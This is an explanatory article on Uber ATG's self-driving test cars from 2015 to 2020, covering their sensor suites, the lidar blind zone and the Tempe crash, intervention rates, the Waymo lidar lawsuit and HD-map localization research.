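# Uber ATG's self-driving system and its test vehicles, 2015–2020

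## Uber ATG's test vehicles, from the Ford Fusion to the Volvo XC90

The Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was the division of the ride-hailing company Uber that developed self-driving cars. Uber created it in Pittsburgh in February 2015 by hiring robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Know Before You Get In a Self-driving Car* (2016). In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer. ATG bought production cars rather than building its own, first Ford Fusion sedans and then Volvo XC90 SUVs. It added a self-driving system made up of sensors, computers and software, which drove the car while a trained operator supervised from the driver's seat.

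The most detailed public account of these cars comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated after one of them struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The NTSB obtained ATG's data and described the hardware in a factual report, *Vehicle Automation Report*, and in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The Fusions and the earliest Volvos never went through such an investigation, so the evidence on them comes mostly from Uber's press statements and from reporters who rode in the cars.

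### From sensors to steering and brakes

A lidar sends out a short pulse of laser light, times the reflection and calculates the distance from the speed of light. An echo that arrives after two-thirds of a microsecond comes from an object about 100 meters away. Many such pulses in all directions produce a 3D picture made of points. The lidar on the XC90's roof, made by Velodyne, covered a full circle and had a range of over 100 meters. In *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, a 2018 conference talk, the ATG engineer Ranney described a spinning unit with 64 lasers.

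Radar works on the same principle but uses radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it gives much less detail of shape. The XC90's radars alternated between a 20-degree scan that reached up to 180 meters and a 90-degree scan that reached 65 meters. Cameras add color and fine detail, so ATG used the forward camera to read traffic lights and signs. According to Ranney, ATG used all three types of sensor because each is particularly good at something and they work better together.

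Computers in the car processed the sensor data. The software found the car's exact position by matching the lidar data to a detailed map recorded in advance (localization). It detected, classified and tracked the objects around the car (perception), and estimated where each would be over the next several seconds (prediction). A planning program then chose a path that followed the route, obeyed traffic rules and kept clear of those objects, and a control program turned the path into commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The software updated the plan as the sensor readings changed, and it made all driving decisions on board.

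### The Ford Fusion

Uber showed its first self-driving car, a Ford Fusion hybrid, on May 19, 2016. *Uber Rolls Out First Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Korosec, 2016) reported that the car carried radars, laser scanners and high-resolution cameras, and that Uber used it to collect map data and test self-driving. Ford was not involved in the project. Uber employees commuted in the cars that spring, and on September 14 selected customers in Pittsburgh began taking free rides, with two Uber employees in the front seats. The size of the first fleet is unclear. *Uber Starts Testing Four Self-Driving Cars on Pittsburgh Streets* (Rash, 2016) reported four cars, while a photo caption in the Associated Press story *Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future* (Kang, 2016) gave the expected number as "dozens".

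The Fusion carried seven lidars, seven radars and 20 cameras in plain view. One lidar was a large spinning unit on the roof, and the others were smaller modules at the front, rear and sides. Rash, drawing on an Uber press release, also listed three inertial measurement units, which sense acceleration and rotation. Uber disclosed little about the computer except that it was custom-made and had its own data storage. A screen showed passengers the lidar picture in bright colors. In place of the cupholders, the operator had a silver button to start the self-driving system and a large red one to stop it.

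The system was far from finished. While a reporter from MIT Technology Review was in the driver's seat, the car stopped in traffic on a bridge and began to steer left into the oncoming lane, and the engineer in the next seat shouted to grab the wheel.

### The first Volvo XC90s

By then Uber had already chosen the Volvo XC90 to succeed the Fusion. Volvo and Uber announced a $300 million alliance on August 18, 2016, with each company paying roughly half. Reuters' *Volvo Partners With Uber on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that under the deal Uber would buy XC90s and install its own self-driving system in them. Uber also decided in 2016 to retire the Fusions, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Star as *Uber’s use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash* (2018).

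Uber displayed one XC90 when it opened the Pittsburgh service to riders in September 2016. The car had a single lidar on a small roof mount, and Uber staff presented its sleeker look as an improvement on the Fusion. The XC90s started work in San Francisco on December 14, 2016. *Uber Is Bringing Self-Driving Cars to San Francisco* (Close, 2016) put the fleet at about a dozen and listed abilities Uber described as new: driving on hills, changing lanes and sharing the road with bicycles. Uber had no California test permit, and the state shut the trial down that month. Uber then sent some of the cars to Arizona.

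### The XC90 at the time of the Tempe crash

The car in the Tempe crash was a 2017 XC90 hybrid. Like every other 2017 XC90 in ATG's fleet, it ran a self-driving system that the NTSB called the Krypton platform. ATG kept 40 of these cars in Tempe and also tested in Scottsdale, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. ATG had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development. In early 2018, while announcing *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* in London, Ranney said that ATG's vehicles had together driven over 2 million miles and made over 50,000 passenger trips.

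Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders’ Guide* (January 2019) calls the cars then in the fleet "Second Generation Volvo vehicles". They were hybrid XC90s with one roof lidar, like the car in Tempe. The public record does not show what had changed since the first generation, and the phrase could also mean that the Fusion was the first generation and the Volvo the second. The number of lidars probably did not change between Volvo generations, because the XC90 on display in September 2016 already had only one, although Close wrote loosely of "laser units" on the San Francisco cars. The NTSB documented a smaller change in the fall of 2017, when ATG mounted a tablet on the dashboard for noting unusual events and cut the crew from two people to one. Before then, a second employee had noted these events on a laptop.

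The sources agree on the single lidar but not on the other sensors.

| Vehicle | Who gave the figures | Lidars | Radars | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Fusion | Uber, in Insurance Journal | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Ford Fusion | Uber press release, in Rash | 7 | no number, 360-degree coverage | 20 |
| Ford Fusion | Kang | "20 spinning lasers" | no number | 7 |
| Volvo XC90 | Uber, in Insurance Journal | 1 | 10 | 7 |
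| Volvo XC90 | NTSB, factual report | 1 | 8 | 10 stated, 11 listed |
| Volvo XC90 | NTSB, final report | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Uber's own figures for both cars come from the same Reuters investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted at greater length as *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018). The figures for the Fusion conflict because Kang's story evidently swapped the numbers of lasers and cameras.

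The discrepancy in the XC90's camera count also has a likely explanation. The NTSB listed two narrow-view cameras and one wide-view camera facing forward, two facing sideways, two facing the rear, and four surround-view cameras for close range. That makes 11, so the "10" in its factual report looks like a slip. Uber's figure of seven may simply leave out the four close-range cameras, which the factual report says were not in use at the time of the crash. The difference in radar counts has no similar explanation, but the NTSB's figure of eight is better supported because it gave a position for each radar (two at the front, two on each side, and two at the rear).

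The XC90 also had 12 ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 meters, for lane changes, parking and picking up passengers. According to the factual report, they too were not in use at the time of the crash, although the NTSB described their purpose in the final report as if they were working.

### The computer in the back

ATG removed the XC90's third row of seats to make room for computers and related equipment. Ranney described several computers of the kind found in data centers, each with standard x86 processors, the Linux operating system and its own storage. The storage held the maps, the trained models and a log of all sensor data and decisions. Perception, prediction and the other tasks ran as separate programs that exchanged short messages, using a small network inside the car to reach programs on other computers. ATG called the computer hardware custom in its guide, probably because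 of how it built and packaged the machines, since the processors were a common type.

The computer produced a lot of heat, so ATG cooled it with liquid. Ranney called the hybrid drive an ample source of power for the instruments, and the cars could also draw power from an outside supply while parked. ATG added a high-voltage line along the passenger side and an extra 12-volt battery under the trunk floor to power the sensors and computer.

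The computer sent braking and steering commands to the Volvo's own control systems through a gateway that ATG called the Vehicle Interface Module. Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking shut off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

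ATG stopped all testing on public roads after the crash. It resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority. Volvo's systems stayed active during self-driving from then on.

### How far the cars drove between interventions

Leaked internal figures that the news site Recode obtained in March 2017 give some idea of how well the system drove. They covered the whole fleet, then 43 active cars in Pennsylvania, Arizona and California. Engadget reported in *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017) that the cars drove 20,354 miles in self-driving mode in the week ending March 8. Operators took over once every 0.8 miles on average. Morris (2017) pointed out in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*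 that this was slightly worse than the 0.9 miles of late January.

The 0.8-mile figure covered takeovers for almost any reason, including unclear lane markings and bad weather. It left out accidental takeovers and those at the end of a trip, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Uber separately tracked "critical" interventions, in which the operator acted to avoid harm or damage. MyJoyOnline reported that the weekly average distance between these varied from 50 to 160 miles during February and was 196 miles in the week of March 8. At one takeover every 0.8 miles and one critical intervention every 196, that week's mileage works out to about 25,000 takeovers, of which roughly 100 were critical. A third measure, the distance between "bad experiences" such as hard stops and jerky driving, fell from 4.5 miles in mid-January to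 2 miles.

The results varied by road. For *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Anand obtained a separate report on Arizona for the week of March 5, 2017. On Scottsdale Road, a straight street with several lanes, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions. On a loop at Arizona State University, they averaged 1.3 miles and covered 449 miles without a critical intervention. Uber told Anand that its count could include handovers near the end of a trip, so the Arizona and fleet figures may count interventions differently. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith thought the numbers suggested that operators often stepped in out of caution, in which case the figures reflect the operators' habits as well as the system's failures.

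As of March 2018, Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a New York Times story based on company documents and two people familiar with the operation. The cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles. Because the 13 miles were a target, not a measured average, they give only a rough idea of how much the system had improved since 2017.

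Wakabayashi compared them with nearly 5,600 miles per takeover in California in 2017 for Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. That comparison exaggerates the gap because Waymo did not report every takeover. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* explained that Waymo simulated what would have happened without the operator and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. Waymo acknowledged many thousands of other handovers a year. But even 10,000 of them, over the 636,000 miles its cars drove in California in the year to November 2016, would mean one every 64 miles, still well above Uber's target.

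### The 2019 XC90 and the sale to Aurora

In June 2019 Uber and Volvo presented another XC90, which Volvo had begun modifying at its factory. It had backup steering and braking, which a car needs to run without an operator, and backup battery power. These systems were designed to stop the car if a main system failed. ATG's earlier XC90s were production cars that it had converted, and they relied on the operator to take over when something failed. In those cars, a loss of high-voltage power shut down the self-driving computer within 30 seconds.

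ATG never put a self-driving car into regular service without an operator. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. Aurora focused on freight and started commercial driverless truck runs in Texas in 2025. Uber now relies on other companies' self-driving cars, and in 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

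## The reduction from seven lidars to one, and Uber's own lidar designs

When Uber replaced the Fusion with the XC90, it dropped the six smaller lidars at the front, rear and sides and kept only the one on the roof. This left a blind zone close to the car, where the roof lidar's beams could pass over low objects. The lidar could still detect the head and chest of an adult standing there, but it could miss a small child, a curb or the wheels of a bicycle. Over the same period, Uber was also designing its own lidars, and a lawsuit by Waymo made some details of them public.

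### How large the blind zone was

A roof lidar of this kind holds each laser at a fixed vertical angle and spins the whole set. The highest beam points slightly upward, the lowest points steeply down, and the lidar collects nothing from the space underneath the lowest beam. If the sensor sits at height H and the lowest beam points at an angle θ below the horizontal, the height of that beam at a distance d from the sensor is

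H − d × tan θ

The beam reaches the ground where this becomes zero, at a distance of H / tan θ.

The NTSB named the manufacturer of the XC90's lidar, Velodyne, but not the model. It was probably the HDL-64E, which has 64 lasers, like the unit that Ranney described. Its range of up to 120 meters also fits the NTSB's "over 100 meters". Velodyne's *HDL-64E Datasheet* includes a photograph of one on a Volvo research car, although the caption does not connect the car with Uber. In the specification for the current version, Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3*, the lowest beam points 24.9 degrees below the horizontal.

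The sensor's height has to be assumed. The XC90 is about 1.8 meters tall, so 2.1 meters is a reasonable estimate with the roof mount. A Fusion is about 30 centimeters lower, so the same lidar on the same mount would be at about 1.8 meters.

| Distance from the sensor | Height of lowest beam, SUV (sensor at 2.1 m) | Height of lowest beam, sedan (sensor at 1.8 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.6 m | 1.3 m |
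| 2 m | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
| 3 m | 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 m | 0.2 m | at the ground |
| Beam reaches the ground at | 4.5 m | 3.9 m |

These distances are measured from the sensor, so part of each one lies over the car. The XC90 is about 2 meters wide. With the lidar on the center line, the blind zone would extend about 3.5 meters from each side of the car, and about 2.5 meters ahead of the bumper if the lidar sat 2 meters behind it. Velodyne gave Reuters a similar estimate, a blind spot of roughly three meters around the vehicle, for the March 2018 investigation into Uber's sensors.

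Former Uber employees told Reuters that the taller car had made the problem worse, and the table supports this. The real difference may have been smaller than the table suggests, because the Fusion carried its lidar on a bulky roof structure of unknown height. Losing the other six lidars mattered more, because a lidar mounted low on the front or side of a car can scan the ground next to it, which a roof unit cannot do at either height.

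### Uber's reasons for using one lidar

Reuters spoke to five former employees and four industry experts and obtained Uber's diagrams of both cars. On the Fusion diagram, Uber had written that the front, rear and side lidars, which it later removed, helped to detect obstacles close to the vehicle and "smaller ones that can get lost in blind spots".

Uber declined to tell Reuters why it had reduced the number of lidars. One former employee recalled the company explaining that it "overdid it" with the sensors on the Fusion, implying that better software would make the additional lidars unnecessary. Uber had also promoted the smaller roof mount as sleeker. Company statements indicated that the Volvo would rely more on radar to address the gap in coverage.

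Raj Rajkumar, who headed Carnegie Mellon University's transportation center and had worked on self-driving cars for over a decade, agreed that radar was supposed to compensate for the lidar's blind spot. The XC90's radars faced in every direction, but they were a poor substitute for lidar when the software had to distinguish a person from a post.

ATG had also fitted surround-view cameras and ultrasonic sensors to cover this space. They covered the nearest 5 meters, slightly more than the 4.5 meters at which the lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground, but neither set was in use at the time of the Tempe crash. The NTSB gave no reason. ATG no longer carried passengers by then, which removed one of the sensors' intended uses, but the cars still changed lanes and parked. With both sets off, the radars and the seven other cameras had to cover whatever the lidar missed near the car.

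Uber referred Reuters' questions about the blind spot to Velodyne, whose president, Marta Hall, said that a car needs a side lidar to see and avoid pedestrians, especially at night. Velodyne would profit from selling more lidars, so its advice is less convincing than its admission of a three-meter gap, which concerned a weakness of its own product. But Uber's competitors used designs that supported Hall's advice. At the time, Waymo used six lidars per car and General Motors five, with smaller units around the body supplementing the one on the roof.

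With only one lidar, the vehicle also had no backup. Perception and localization both relied on the lidar, so a fault would affect both. In response to a sensor fault, the system sounded an alert and immediately handed control to the operator.

### The near miss with a truck

A former employee who had worked on tests of both cars told Reuters that during a test run in late 2016, the Volvo did not detect a delivery truck's tailgate lift extended into the street and nearly hit it at 35 mph. Uber would not discuss individual incidents but said an engineer reviewed every one.

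The blind zone alone cannot explain this near miss. At 35 mph a car covers 4.5 meters in about 0.3 seconds, so the system must already have missed the lift from farther away, where the lidar's beams reach the road. The lift may have been too thin. The beams of an HDL-64E are 0.4 degrees apart, which leaves a vertical gap of about 14 centimeters at 20 meters, and a flat metal platform seen edge-on could fit between two of them. Alternatively, the lidar may have detected the lift and the software discarded the points. A second, lower lidar would have helped in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

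### Whether the blind zone caused the Tempe crash

Reuters published its investigation ten days after the crash, before anyone outside the crash investigation had seen the car's data. It did not conclude whether the blind spot had contributed. Richard Murray, an engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology, suggested a software failure as another possibility, but thought this would be surprising on an otherwise empty road.

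Data the NTSB later published make the blind zone a very unlikely cause. The lidar first registered Elaine Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 45 mph, or about 20 meters per second. She was therefore a little over 100 meters away, close to the limit of the lidar's range. ATG's own figures give the same result. After the crash, it equated 4.5 seconds with about 88 meters.

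At 100 meters, the beams of an HDL-64E are about 70 centimeters apart vertically, so only two or three would have hit a standing adult. The lidar kept detecting Herzberg as the car approached, and in more detail. Every classification that the NTSB listed after the first lidar detection came from lidar data. She would have entered the blind zone only about 2.5 meters in front of the bumper, roughly 0.15 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer have stopped. Even then, the beams would have reached her upper body. The recorded failure was in how the software classified her and predicted her path.

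This is an inference from the NTSB's timeline, as the agency did not publish a calculation of the blind zone. It is consistent with the rest of the record, since the self-driving system reported no sensor faults on that trip and the NTSB did not mention the number of lidars in its statement of probable cause.

None of this means that one lidar was enough. Herzberg was crossing a wide road well ahead of the car, where a roof lidar works best. A cyclist beside a car that is about to turn, or a child in front of one that is about to pull away, would be much harder to detect. ATG's earlier crashes provide little evidence about such situations. Its records for September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into ATG's car. ATG's car hit something in two cases, one of which involved a bent bicycle-lane bollard that was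 partly in its lane. A roof lidar could have trouble detecting an object that low and thin, but the NTSB did not specify which model of car was involved or whether the sensors had missed the bollard.

### Fuji and Spider

Uber was trying to develop its own lidar while its test cars used Velodyne's. Cost was an obvious incentive. Velodyne's most advanced unit cost as much as $75,000 in 2017, according to Business Insider's *Uber isn't even using the custom self-driving-car tech*, and Waymo said it had cut the price of lidar by 90% by building it in-house.

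*Uber hits back at Waymo in auto lidar court battle* (2017), from the trade site Optics.org, summarizes a court filing in which Uber described its early lidar work. ATG began meeting lidar manufacturers soon after it opened in 2015. Its lead lidar researcher, Scott Boehmke, chose a design with separate lenses for outgoing and returning light. By late 2015 ATG was working on a custom beam pattern, and in March 2016 it agreed with a partner to build a "dual-stack" lidar with 64 channels.

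The beam pattern matters because beams spaced at equal angles cover the road unevenly. With a sensor 2.1 meters up and beams 0.4 degrees apart, the two lowest beams reach the ground 8 centimeters apart, but two neighboring beams that reach it 50 to 60 meters away land about 10 meters apart. In a lidar with several lasers behind one lens, the position of each laser determines the direction of its beam, so an engineer can improve coverage at a distance by placing the lasers for the far beams closer together.

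Uber acquired a second lidar project in August 2016, when it bought the self-driving truck company Otto for about $680 million. Otto's co-founder Anthony Levandowski, who had been a leading engineer at Waymo until that January, took charge of Uber's self-driving program. Uber continued Otto's work on a lidar called Spider until late October 2016, when it switched to a design called Fuji. These dates come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (2017), which Judge William Alsup wrote early in Waymo's lawsuit.

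Spider never became a working prototype. The best clue to its design is a document Otto submitted to the state of Nevada that described a custom lidar with 64 lasers emitting 6.4 million beams a second. An HDL-64E produces about 1.3 million points a second when it records one echo per pulse, so Otto was aiming for almost five times as many measurements. Uber's lawyers first told the court that the document referred to Fuji or a Velodyne unit. Waymo replied that it described Spider, and Uber did not dispute this.

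Fuji had four lenses, two to send out laser light and two to receive it, and two optical cavities, the enclosed spaces behind the lenses. Presumably each cavity served one pair of lenses. Waymo's lidar had one cavity and one lens, which both sent and received light. A shared lens makes the unit compact and keeps the outgoing and returning light on the same line. Separate lenses need more careful alignment, but they make it easier to keep stray laser light away from the detectors. Much else about Fuji remains secret because the court redacted the technical details.

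### Waymo's case against Uber

Waymo sued Uber and Otto on February 23, 2017, for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets, accusing them of taking its technology to avoid the time, risk and expense of developing their own. Waymo had found that Levandowski downloaded over 14,000 confidential files in December 2015, a few weeks before he resigned. A year later, a supplier that worked for both companies accidentally sent a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board. Waymo thought the board closely resembled the one in its own lidar, Grizzly Bear 3.

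Uber said that it had started on Fuji before it hired Levandowski and that searches had found none of the files on its servers. TTNews' *Uber Tells Court That Otto's Self-Driving Sensors Aren't Stolen From Google* reported that Boehmke had worked with engineers from Tyto Lidar, a company that came to Uber with Levandowski. Uber said Tyto had employed no former Waymo staff, but Waymo said Levandowski had secretly founded Tyto while he was still at Waymo.

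Waymo's patent claims covered a lens shared by outgoing and returning light. Waymo's expert had predicted from the circuit board drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's lidar would have one. When Fuji turned out to have separate lenses, Alsup called the expert "flat-out wrong". Waymo then redirected its patent claims at Spider, and Fortune (2017) reported that it accused Uber of concealing that device. Uber had already abandoned Spider, so the court had nothing to stop. Waymo dropped the Spider patent claims that July, according to BuzzFeed News' *Waymo Drops Nearly All Of Its Patent Claims In Self-Driving Lawsuit*.

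Waymo's trade secret claims were stronger, because a lidar can have a different lens system and still copy the parts behind the lenses. Alsup found that Fuji matched Grizzly Bear 3 in two respects, the position of the laser diodes at the edge of the circuit board and the arrangement of boards and diodes. The exact values are blacked out. An Uber engineer testified that one of them had little importance even in Waymo's lidar and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not find this explanation credible. In *Waymo vs. Uber*, Harris listed further similarities, including a cylindrical lens assembly and guide holes for pins. Those came from questions that Waymo's lawyers asked Levandowski, who refused to answer, so they are allegations and not findings.

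Judge Alsup also criticized Waymo. It had claimed 121 trade secrets, and he concluded that not all of them qualified. He dismissed one, a broad claim about the spacing of lasers behind a lens, as "Optics 101".

In May 2017, Alsup ordered Uber to remove Levandowski from all lidar work, do everything in its power to get the files returned, and let Waymo inspect its lidar development. The searches of Uber's servers could not rule out that Levandowski had used the files, because Alsup accepted that he could have consulted them on his own devices without leaving a trace at Uber. But Alsup refused to halt work on Fuji, or even to ban the two disputed features, because the harm to Uber would have been out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far.

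The case went to trial in February 2018, and the companies settled on the fifth day (Haynes Boone, *Russ Emerson in Law.com*, 2018). The jury never decided whether Fuji contained Waymo's trade secrets.

### What the test cars used

Uber's test fleet almost certainly did not drive with the company's own lidars before the Tempe crash. In April 2017 Uber told the court that it had never installed an in-house lidar on any vehicle and had used only commercially available units on the road. Uber had a legal interest in saying so, but the NTSB found a Velodyne lidar on the car that crashed in Tempe 11 months later and reported that the other 2017 XC90s ran the same system.

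Accounts differ on whether Otto's trucks had lidar. TTNews reported Uber's position that they had none, whereas the court described them in its *Order re Motions for Partial Summary Judgment* (2017) as equipped with Velodyne lidars. In neither account did the trucks use Uber's own lidar.

Patents are weak evidence of what later happened to the lidar work. Patent Leaderboard's *James Allen Haslim* lists an inventor with patents under Uber, its subsidiary UATC and Aurora, and his most recent ones, from 2024 and 2025, are for lidar. Patents can take years to be granted, so the inventions may date from his time at ATG or from after the sale.

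Waymo has also reduced its lidar count since 2018. Its Jaguar I-Pace robotaxis, in service in 2025, have five lidars, one on the roof and four lower around the body to detect nearby objects. The successor system Waymo announced in August 2024 has four lidars in total.

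## High-definition maps and how the car located itself

ATG's cars used two kinds of map. One was an ordinary road map, like those on a phone, that showed how streets connect. The other was a high-definition (HD) map, a 3D recording of each route with its lanes, curbs, signals and traffic rules. The navigation program took the passenger's destination from Uber's dispatch system and used the road map to choose the streets. The car then needed the HD map to find its exact position on those streets and look up the rules there.

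### How ATG made an HD map

To map a route, an employee drove one of the self-driving cars along it by hand while the lidar, cameras and other sensors recorded the surroundings. The car also recorded its speed and rate of turn. ATG calibrated the sensors beforehand, since a lidar mounted at a slightly wrong angle would shift everything in the map.

The recording included whatever traffic was on the road that day, so a parked car could have become a permanent part of the mapped street if it had been left in. Ranney explained that an algorithm removed the vehicles and that people then checked the map, including its traffic laws. The finished map contained road markings, curbs, signals, signs, the slope and curvature of the road, and fixed objects such as buildings. ATG then loaded it onto the cars.

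Human checking is slow, so researchers looked for ways to automate parts of the work. *Hierarchical Recurrent Attention Networks for Structured Online Maps* (Homayounfar, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that traces lane boundaries in lidar data. The network is modeled on a human annotator, who first counts the lanes and then draws them one by one. Raquel Urtasun, a member of the team, worked at both ATG and the University of Toronto and also took part in the ATG studies described below.

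### How the car found its position

GPS alone cannot keep a car in its lane because it is typically accurate to about 3 meters. The through lanes on Mill Avenue, where the Tempe crash happened, are 4.1 meters wide, so an XC90 centered in one has about 1 meter to spare on each side.

ATG therefore used GPS only for a rough position when the operator switched the self-driving system on. The software then compared live lidar readings with the lidar data in the map to find the position where the two matched best. Motion sensors helped refine the result. Ranney put the accuracy at "single-digit centimeters", even between tall buildings, where GPS works poorly.

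This method needs distinctive surroundings. Uber's engineering director, Raffi Krikorian, told Bloomberg in 2016 that bridges were "really hard". He said Pittsburgh had about 500 of them. Business Insider India explained that bridges have few landmarks, such as buildings, for the car to compare with its map. Mother Jones' *Driverless Taxis Are Coming to Pittsburgh* quoted Bloomberg's account of a test drive across the Allegheny River, in which the car sounded a chime for the driver to take the wheel and resumed control a few seconds later.

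Iterative closest point (ICP), a common technique for locating a car on a map, shifts and rotates the live lidar points until they lie as close as possible to the points in the map. On a bridge or highway, ICP can use the guardrails to find the car's sideways position but not its position along the road, because the guardrails look the same 10 meters farther on. In *Learning to Localize Using a LiDAR Intensity Map*, ATG researchers Bârsan, Wang and colleagues (2020) also used the strength of the reflected light. Paint and asphalt reflect laser light differently, so lane markings and other patterns on the road show up even where the shapes around the car barely change.

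Their map was an image of the ground from above, with pixels 5 centimeters wide. They built it from several drives along the same road and removed moving objects. While driving, the system went through these steps:

1. It combined the last half second of lidar data into a similar image, 30 meters long and 24 meters wide.
2. Two neural networks converted the live image and the map into a form in which they could be compared directly, even if the lidar was poorly calibrated.
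3. The system estimated the car's position from its wheel and motion sensors and tried out positions and headings around that estimate, within a range of 1 meter in each direction and 2.5 degrees of rotation. In steps of 5 centimeters and half a degree, that makes about 2,000 candidates.
4. It scored each candidate x by multiplying three terms:

   score(x) = lidar match(x) × agreement with GPS(x) × agreement with the car's motion(x)

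5. It took a weighted average of the candidates, in which the best-scoring ones counted most. This kept the estimated position from jumping.

The whole process ran 15 times a second. The researchers trained the networks on highway driving and tested them on 282 kilometers of other highways. A second test used a different model of lidar on a mix of highways and city streets in another state. They counted a drive as a failure if the error exceeded 1 meter at any point.

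| Method | Highway, median error | Highway, failures | Mixed roads and other lidar, median error | Mixed roads and other lidar, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors only | 12.2 m | 100% | 4.7 m | 84.3% |
| ICP | 5.4 cm | 7.1% | 16.4 cm | 37.5% |
| Learned matching | 6.5 cm | 0% | 11.7 cm | 2.0% |

ICP had a slightly smaller median error on the highway, but the difference means little because the reference positions were uncertain by up to several centimeters. The failures matter much more, since a car that is usually accurate to 5 centimeters but occasionally off by over a meter can end up in the wrong lane. ICP's errors on the mixed roads also fit the guardrail explanation, with a median of 2.6 centimeters sideways and 15.3 centimeters along the road.

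The published method may not have run on ATG's test fleet, and it differed from the fleet's system in at least one way. The learned method used GPS in every update, whereas the NTSB found that ATG's 2017 XC90s did not use GPS to verify their position along the route. The study does show that lidar and a recorded map could achieve the accuracy Ranney described.

### Driving a mapped route in Tempe

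The car in the Tempe crash was on one of five test routes in the area, an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. According to the NTSB, ATG's cars had traveled it about 50,000 times. If every trip had covered the whole loop, the total would be about 560,000 miles, over a quarter of the 2 million miles Ranney gave for the entire fleet at about that time. That share seems high for a single route, so many trips may have covered only part of the loop.

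The operator could switch on the self-driving system only on a mapped route. Before the car left the mapped area, the system sounded an alert for the operator to take over. If the operator did not respond, the system sounded another alert when it disengaged and began to slow the car gradually.

The mapped route also served as the car's initial motion plan, which the software then adjusted for traffic and other obstacles. Before the crash, for example, the car was due to turn right at Curry Road, just beyond the crash site, and 3.6 seconds before impact the software planned to slow down for the turn. By 1.5 seconds before impact, the car had lost about 1 mph because of the turn, not in reaction to Elaine Herzberg. A few seconds earlier, the car had sped up from 35 mph because the speed limit rose. The limit probably came from the map, although the forward camera could also read signs.

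Most of the driving software used the map, according to Ranney. The planning program applied speed limits and turn restrictions, and the prediction program took lanes and crosswalks into account.

ATG also limited testing in Tempe to urban and rural roads, excluding highways, and to speeds of up to 45 mph. The cars could drive themselves at any time of day, but not in heavy rain, in heavy snow or when there was snow on the road. The software restricted self-driving to mapped routes, but the operator had to judge the weather and switch the system off if necessary. The NTSB did not specify whether the software also enforced the 45 mph cap.

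The crash trip was within all these limits. The road was mapped and dry, and the car was traveling at no more than 45 mph. Restricting a car to mapped streets means it has to handle fewer unfamiliar intersections and road layouts, but people can still cross those streets in unexpected places.

### What the map contributed to detection

An HD map makes driving easier because the software does not have to work out the permanent features of a street while the car is moving. It can concentrate on vehicles and people, and it can plan a path close to the center of a known lane. The map can also help the software detect those vehicles and people, as *HDNET* (Yang, Liang and Urtasun, 2020) showed with an experiment first presented in 2018.

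Uber ATG researchers gave a lidar-based detector the ground height and road outline from the map. A slope of only 1 degree raises the road by 1.2 meters over 70 meters, so a car on it appears at an unexpected height, which misleads the detector. Subtracting the mapped ground height from the height of each lidar point corrects this. The road outline helps because most of the relevant moving objects are on the road.

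The researchers tested the detector on ATG driving data and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when the detector finds real objects and falls when it makes false detections. Without a map, the detector scored 81.8 overall and 61.0 for objects 50 to 70 meters away. With a map made in advance, it scored 84.2 and 66.5. The map made practically no difference within 10 meters. It probably helped more at long range because few laser beams hit a distant object, so the detector has to rely more on context.

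Yang and colleagues also had the system estimate the ground and the road from a single turn of the lidar. This improved the overall score about half as much as the prepared map did, to 83.1, but added less than 2 points at 50 to 70 meters. Computing each frame took 47 milliseconds instead of 17.

The detector could become too dependent on the map. When it was trained with the road outline always present and then tested without it, its score fell by 11.6 points. Leaving the outline out at random during training reduced that drop to 0.2 points. The outline also worked better as a hint than as a strict rule. Using it to exclude detections outside the road lowered the score by 1.1 points because the detector could not recover from errors in the outline.

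ATG researchers also used maps for forecasting. *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (Casas, Gulino and colleagues, 2020) described a model that predicted the movements of all the road users in a scene together, using an HD map and lidar data.

### The cost of depending on maps

Someone has to map every street and check the map before a car can drive itself there, and then keep the map current. Localization can still work after small changes to a street. Bârsan and colleagues showed their system finding its position even though the crosswalk markings had changed since the mapping. But an outdated map could still give the rest of the software the wrong crosswalk markings. Such errors are likely in construction zones, and ATG's cars had trouble with those in early 2018, although outdated maps may not have been the cause.

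New sensors can also make a map obsolete. The strength of a lidar's reflections varies between manufacturers and even between the lasers of one unit, so earlier methods that relied on this strength required careful calibration and new maps whenever the lidar changed. Uber was developing its own lidars, and with such a method it would have had to remap its routes before replacing the Velodyne units. The learned method was meant to avoid this, and its results with a second lidar suggest that it largely did.

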